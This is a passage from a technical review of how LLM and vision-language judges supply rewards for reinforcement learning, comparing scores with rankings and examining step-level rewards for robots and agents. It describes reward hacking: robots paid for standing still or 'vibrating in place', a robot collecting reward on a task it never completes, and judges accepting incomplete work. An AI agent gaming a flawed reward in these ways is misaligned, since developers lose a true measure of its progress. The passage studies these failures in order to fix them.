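A forced ranking does more harm when there are no real differences between the outputs. If eight summaries are equally good and all get an 8, pointwise scores correctly produce no update, while a strict ranking produces a full-sized update. Rankings also hide how large a difference is. If seven summaries are equally good and the eighth invents its sources, scores of 8 and 2 give the bad summary an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others 0.38. A ranking gives the bad summary only −1.53 and assigns the others advantages between −1.09 and 1.53 at random.

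Comparisons have their own bias, since the order in which candidates appear affects the judgement. ArenaRL reduces this effect by judging both orders, and Tournament-GRPO reduces it by shuffling the rollouts. However, Tournament-GRPO's prompt includes a sample reply that names candidate 1 as the winner, which might favour whichever rollout comes first.

Comparisons can also contradict each other, as when summary A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The *RRC* method has the judge compare each pair several times, takes a majority vote, and resolves contradictions in favour of the preferences with the most votes. A knockout is unlikely to reveal a contradiction because a rollout leaves after its first loss.

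A model that ranks the whole group at once avoids contradictions, and *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) trains one for this purpose. In its training data, correct responses rank above incorrect ones, and equally correct responses are ordered mainly by a reward model that scores each one alone. The ranking model therefore learns partly from the kind of score it is meant to improve on.

### Were the pointwise baselines good enough?

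ArenaRL, Tournament-GRPO and RankBuffer all beat pointwise scores, but none of the papers describes a baseline that used expected scores. This omission matters because Wang, Zhang and Choi found that expected scores can break many ties without any comparisons.

The baselines in *Tournament-GRPO* and *RankBuffer* used one printed score from 0 to 10, either for the whole response or for each criterion. The *Tournament-GRPO* prompt described only the two ends of the scale and gave 7.5 as a sample score. That sample could act as an anchor and pull the scores closer together, but *Tournament-GRPO* didn't test a prompt without it.

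The baselines also didn't use repeated scores. ArenaRL makes 28 calls for eight rollouts, which would be enough for three or four pointwise scores per rollout. If their errors were independent, averaging them would cut the noise almost in half. A fair test would give both methods the same judge, input and amount of computation.

The *RRC* experiments come closest to testing expected scores. In their baseline, the judge compares a rollout with a reference response, and the reward is the probability that the judge prefers the rollout. This is an expected score on a two-value scale, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Ranking the rollouts instead of using this reward raised performance on AlpacaEval 2, a set of chat prompts, from 35.8% to 41.3%. But Wang and colleagues note that these probabilities often collapse when the judge reasons before it answers, so the result is weak evidence about expected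 scores on a finer scale.

### Why a reward curve goes flat

The average reward can stay flat during training while the agent is still improving, because the judge has no higher scores left to give. Developers often plot this average and take a flat curve as a sign that the agent has stopped learning. The average can also rise without the agent improving, as the darkening images showed.

With rankings, the reward curve is even less informative. ArenaRL's rewards average 0.5 in every group, however good the rollouts are, so Yang and colleagues use separate tests instead of the curve to decide whether training has converged.

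To find out why a reward curve is flat, a developer can save the policy at the start and end of the flat stretch and have both versions attempt the same new tasks. People or a different judge compare each pair of results in both orders, without knowing which version produced which result. If the later version wins clearly more than half the time, the agent was still improving and the training judge had no higher scores left to give. With 100 tasks, a 60% win rate is two standard errors above an even split, so detecting a smaller improvement takes more tasks.

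A win rate near 50% suggests that the agent has stopped improving, and the judge may be the cause. To check, the developer can have the judge score each rollout in a group several times and see whether scores vary more between rollouts than between repeated scorings of the same rollout. If they don't, the judge is giving the policy almost nothing to learn from.

People or a stronger judge can then compare pairs of rollouts from the same group. If they consistently agree on the winners, real differences remain and a better reward might restart learning. If they can't agree, the rollouts are probably about equally good, and changing the judge's scale is unlikely to help.

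## Numeric scores for agents that act over many steps

A judge scores a research summary once, at the end, but it can score a robot, a game player or a web agent after every step. The training code then adds up these rewards over the whole rollout (an "episode" in robotics), which makes two scale-use biases more harmful. A judge that scores everything too high rewards the agent for taking more steps, and a judge that rounds its scores can hide most of the agent's progress. The judge is often a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, so a bad score may come from a misread image rather than a scale-use bias.

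### Paid to stand still

Suppose a judge scores each step of a robot's task from 0 to 10, and the code divides each score by ten. When nothing notable happens, the judge gives a 5. A robot that stands still until the 20-step limit therefore earns 20 × 0.5 = 10. Another robot finishes the task in ten steps, which ends the episode. Its scores are 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10, so it earns 7.1, and training on these totals would teach the robot to stand still.

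If the judge scored every step 5 points lower, the idle robot would earn 0 and the successful one 2.1. A constant shift has reversed which behaviour pays more. A shift of $b$ per step changes the total for an episode of $T$ steps to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t+b)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t+bT$$

Subtracting the group's average leaves $b(T-\bar T)$, so a shift that would cancel for single scores now cancels only if all episodes have the same length. Ending the episode at success causes this problem because it is equivalent to giving every later step a reward of zero. If the successful robot stayed in place for ten more steps and kept receiving scores of 10, it would earn 17.1.

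Researchers found this problem before language-model judges existed. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes it in imitation learning, where a network rewards an agent for resembling an expert. Some agents kept collecting positive rewards without trying to solve the task. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this survival bias. The opposite is termination bias, in which negative rewards encourage an agent to end the episode early.

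Developers can change the reward in several ways. For example, discounting multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

| Change to the reward | Idle for 20 steps | Success in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.1 |
| Discounting with $\gamma$ = 0.99 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Discounting with $\gamma$ = 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Cost of 0.4 per step | 2 | 3.1 |
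| Cost of 0.8 per step | −6 | −0.9 |
| Bonus of 5 for success | 10 | 12.1 |
| Score for the last step only | 0.5 | 1 |

Discounting barely helps, because a discount factor of 0.9 makes the two totals almost equal but also shrinks a reward 20 steps away to 12% of its size, which is a poor fit for long tasks.

A time penalty makes success score higher once the penalty exceeds 0.29 per step, but if it is too high, giving up scores best. With a penalty of 0.8 per step, a robot that ends the episode after one step, perhaps by knocking the object off the table, loses 0.3 in total, while a successful robot loses 0.9.

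A bonus for success has to exceed 2.9 in this example. With a limit of 200 steps, it would have to exceed 92.9, because the idle robot could then earn 100. Scoring only the last step removes the dependence on length, but it doesn't show which steps helped.

### Progress that arrives in jumps

Another option is to reward the change in estimated progress. The judge estimates progress $p_t$ on a scale from 0 to 100, and the reward for a step is $p_{t+1}-p_t$, so the rewards for the episode add up to the final estimate minus the initial one. A constant shift in the judge's estimates cancels out, and an idle robot earns no reward no matter how long it waits.

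Rounding causes a different problem. In a second example, the robot's progress rises by 2 points per step from 41 to 59, and the judge rounds it to the nearest ten, with 45 and 55 rounded up.

| Progress | 41 | 43 | 45 | 47 | 49 | 51 | 53 | 55 | 57 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's estimate | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Reward | | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

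Nine equally useful steps receive seven rewards of 0 and two of 10. The total of 20 is close to the true 18, but the timing is wrong. An algorithm that credits each action with later rewards can still learn from these scores, though more slowly. The penalty for a small slip is also too large, since falling back from 45 to 43 loses 10 points instead of 2.

Discounting makes the timing matter more. With a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the step from 53 to 55 earns 10, while the step from 45 to 47 gets credit only for that same jump, which comes four steps later and is discounted to 6.6. A time penalty of 1 point per step should leave every step with a net reward of 1, but after rounding, seven steps get −1 and two get 9. A large reward for finishing the task gives credit to every step of a successful episode regardless of rounding, but it doesn't help an agent whose episodes all end at 59.

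Measuring progress less often reduces the number of zeros. *Agentic-VLA* (2026) uses a model trained to estimate progress to compare the start and end of each sub-goal, then adds up the weighted changes. In the illustration, a single comparison of 41 with 59 would give a reward of 20 but wouldn't show which steps earned it.

A developer might also reward only score increases. *Dejavu* (2025) rewards a robot for matching images retrieved from past experience, and warns that a robot could find a similar-looking pose and keep "vibrating in place". Part of its solution is to reward only positive progress. That rule would be risky with a noisy judge. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, an idle robot gains an average of 2.8 points per step from random increases and loses nothing from the decreases. Over 20 steps it would gain about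 56 points, more than half the value of the whole task.

### Early comparisons with raw scores

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a vision-language model gives better rewards by comparing images or by scoring them. In one method, the judge compared two images from the agent's experience and chose the one closer to the goal. In the other, it scored one image from 0 to 1. Both methods used the same number of judge calls. Each trained a small network to predict the judge's answers, and this network supplied the reward at every step.

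Comparisons led to better policies than scores on all seven tasks, which included balancing a pole, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and folding a cloth. On six of the tasks, they also matched or beat comparisons based on the simulator's own reward. The learning curves average five runs, so chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

For the drawer task, the researchers also plotted the rewards along an expert's successful attempt. The network trained on scores gave a reward of zero throughout, even as the drawer opened. Wang and colleagues think most of the judge's scores during training were 0, so the network learned to predict 0 everywhere. They don't report how often each score appeared. The judge's zeros could have been correct, since an untrained robot produces mostly images of a closed drawer. The prompt may also have contributed to the zeros, because it defined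 1 as achieving the goal but didn't define intermediate scores such as 0.3 or 0.6.

Comparisons don't solve the problem of the idle robot. Both this experiment and the next one train the reward $r$ so that the probability of preferring image $A$ to image $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so the judge's choices can't determine whether an idle step should earn 0.5 or −0.5. A developer whose episodes vary in length still has to set that level some other way.

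*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways to get a reward from a language model. The model could give a score from 0 to 5, compare two observations, write a reward program, or supply internal representations that are then compared with a description of the goal. The tests covered web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each.

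Only comparisons worked well in all four settings. Raw scores did nearly as well on the web tasks, which had short episodes, but much worse in NetHack. Without a count of the scores, we can't tell whether they clustered or the model misjudged which positions were promising. On a robot task that involved sweeping an object into a hole, even comparisons led to only 15% success. Training the judge on as few as about 100 captioned images improved the policy considerably without any change to a scoring scale, which suggests that poor vision was a problem.

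The NetHack experiments also addressed repeated rewards for the same observation. An earlier method had divided each reward by the cube of the number of times the agent had seen that observation in the episode. This would cut the idle robot's total from 10 to about 0.6, while a robot that saw ten different scenes would keep its 7.1. Klissarov and colleagues got similar performance without counting by having the judge compare sequences of observations and telling it to avoid repetition.

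### A few rating levels, used unevenly

A year later, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported results that seemed to contradict the case for comparisons. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate a robot's behaviour on a scale with a few levels, such as "bad", "average" and "good". Policies trained on these ratings were more successful than those trained with Wang and colleagues' method on three simulated robot tasks and four kinds of household task, except for opening a drawer, where the two were about equal.

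Early in training, most of the judge's ratings were "bad", and the network that learned from them tended to predict "bad" for everything, much as the earlier network had predicted 0 for the drawer. Luu and colleagues changed the training so that every batch contained all the rating levels and rare levels counted for more. They also used an error measure that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Removing either change hurt performance, and the new error measure mattered more.

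This suggests that raw scores failed earlier at least partly because of how the reward network was trained. But the newer experiment also replaced numbers with words and used a newer Gemini model, and it didn't apply the improved training to scores from 0 to 1. Comparisons were also at a disadvantage on the household tasks, where a limit of 1,500 judge calls across 20 tasks allowed only 75 comparisons per task.

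As the agents learned, "good" ratings became more common on the robot tasks. On the household tasks, "average" ratings became more common, but "good" stayed rare because success occurs only at the last step of an episode. The uneven ratings therefore at least partly reflected what the agents were doing, so they are not good evidence that the judge avoids some levels.

The scale itself did affect performance. The researchers tried two, three and four levels on two tasks. Two levels worked best for sweeping an object into a hole, where the object is either in the hole or not, while three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be partly open. Four levels lowered performance on both tasks, and the judge sometimes rated a fully opened drawer "bad" or "very bad" on that scale.

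To check consistency, Luu and colleagues had the judge rate the same expert attempts ten times at temperature zero. On a three-level scale, its "good" and "bad" ratings matched success or failure 90% of the time for sweeping, but only 65% for the drawer and 67% for a ball-kicking task. These figures varied by only about 4 points between repeats, which they take as a sign that the inconsistencies are minor. However, a judge that is wrong about a third of the time in every repeat probably makes many of the same mistakes each time, and averaging repeated ratings wouldn't correct those.

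Ratings also helped a real robot that learned from recorded demonstrations. It opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% when its only reward came at the end of a demonstration and 23% when it copied the demonstrations. This supports using ratings as a reward, though the test didn't include rewards based on raw scores or comparisons.

### Progress estimates from newer models

More recent work offers better evidence about how models use a progress scale. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 14 vision-language models a demonstration of a robot task and one image from partway through an attempt at it, and asked for the percentage completed. The test had 3,325 images from 240 attempts. The table shows some results for demonstrations that consisted of images. The correlation measures how well a model ordered the images within each attempt.

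| Model | Normalised error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.9 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.2 | 0.807 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27.0 | 0.600 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 38.9 | 0.415 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.2 | 0.328 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 65.2 | −0.223 |
| ProgressLM-3B (trained for the task) | 13.8 | 0.901 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the very low, negative and undefined correlations to models whose progress estimates clustered at extreme values or at a few separate ones. One small model's correlation was undefined when the demonstration was written instead of shown, probably because its estimates didn't vary within an attempt.

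Qwen2.5-VL-72B also had trouble with vision on the same benchmark. Its correlation was 0.839 when the image came from the same camera position as the demonstration, but 0.507 when it came from a different one. The progress scale was the same in both cases, so the drop must come mainly from difficulty matching the scenes. GPT-5's correlation was 0.894 for both positions.

Even GPT-5's ordering of images doesn't guarantee a useful reward for each step. Its errors are large compared with a step that advances a task by 2 points, so the change between its estimates before and after the step can easily have the wrong sign unless both are wrong by a similar amount in the same direction.

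*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) describes two faults in raw progress estimates. Some show isolated spikes where the model reports progress that hasn't happened, and some reach 100 before the robot has finished. When rewards are based on changes in the estimate, reaching 100 too early leaves no reward for the remaining steps. The method smooths the estimates and uses them only for the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps, as initial guidance on which situations are promising.

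*TOPReward* (2026) calculates progress from token probabilities instead of printed numbers. It argues that printing accurate numbers in the right format requires skills that have little to do with understanding a video. The method resembles the expected score and could recover small changes that a rounded estimate hides, but only if the model detected them in the video.

Raw progress scores can help on one task and hurt on another. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), robots learned to copy demonstrations, and progress scores determined how much weight each part of a demonstration received. One version used scores from Qwen3-VL without special training, and another used scores from a model trained to judge robots. The table shows successes in 60 attempts.

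| Task | No scores | Qwen3-VL's scores | Trained model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Put a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Take a tissue out of a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The losses on the drawer and the gains on the tissue box are too large to be due to chance. But the robots did not practise and collect new rewards, so these results don't show what would happen if an agent could exploit the judge's errors.

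### Misread scenes and false success

Many of the worst scores have nothing to do with a judge favouring certain numbers, and a finer scale wouldn't fix them. *RoboReward* (2026) has models give one score out of 5 for a whole episode, which avoids rewarding robots for taking longer. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, was off by 0.91 points on average. It gave a 5 to a robot that never opened the drawer and a 2 to one that did. It also gave a 5 to a robot still holding a toy above the towel where it should have put it down.

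Some researchers conclude that vision-language models should only decide whether a task succeeded. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the model at most once per episode and show it the image most similar to a generated example of success. Their method beat five others on all 12 simulated tasks and three real ones. It also added a detailed reward for following the generated example, so the gain can't be attributed to yes-or-no verdicts alone.

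In tests, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on the images it was given. On a tap-closing task, it was 100% accurate with reference images and 42% accurate without them. When the robot's arm was in an unusual position, the judge correctly identified 20% of successes and 80% of failures. This means it said "yes" to 20% of the images in both groups, so its answers carried no information about success.

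Liu and colleagues also add the verdict to the reward for every step of the episode. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but if episodes ended on success, a slow success would earn more total reward than a fast one.

Judges of computer-use agents usually give either one verdict on the whole episode or a score for each step. *SeekJudge* (2026) notes that a single verdict doesn't identify which steps went wrong. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that scoring each step usually takes more judge calls as the episode gets longer, and that errors can accumulate. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reduces the number of calls by scoring several actions in one reply. It prompts the judge to assess separately whether an action worked and whether it was the right action, but earlier scores in the reply could still influence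 later ones.

Yes-or-no judges also have serious faults. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges of computer tasks most often failed by accepting incomplete work, because they relied more on the agent's text history than on the screen. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot collected more and more reward from a yes-or-no judge on a nut-assembly task that it never completed. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), however, the agents' true rewards rose along with the model's rewards for as long as the agents were trained.

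Developers can correct for some of these errors if they know how common they are. Suppose a judge accepts a share $\alpha$ of failures and rejects a share $\beta$ of successes. For an episode with a true result $y$ of 0 or 1, its average verdict is

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,y$$

Subtracting the false-positive rate $\alpha$ from the judge's verdict and dividing by $1-\alpha-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the false-negative rate, gives the right reward on average. If the error rates are the same for every task, this correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, so it should matter most when the rates differ between tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) trained agents with a correction for such errors, using one verdict on the final screenshot. Success rates were 5.1 percentage points higher on average than with uncorrected verdicts.

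A simulator records the true state of the task, which can help a developer tell a scale-use bias from a misread image. The developer can have the judge score images and accurate written descriptions of the same states. If the scores cluster only for the images, the judge is probably misreading them. If they cluster for the descriptions too, changing the scale or using the expected score may help.
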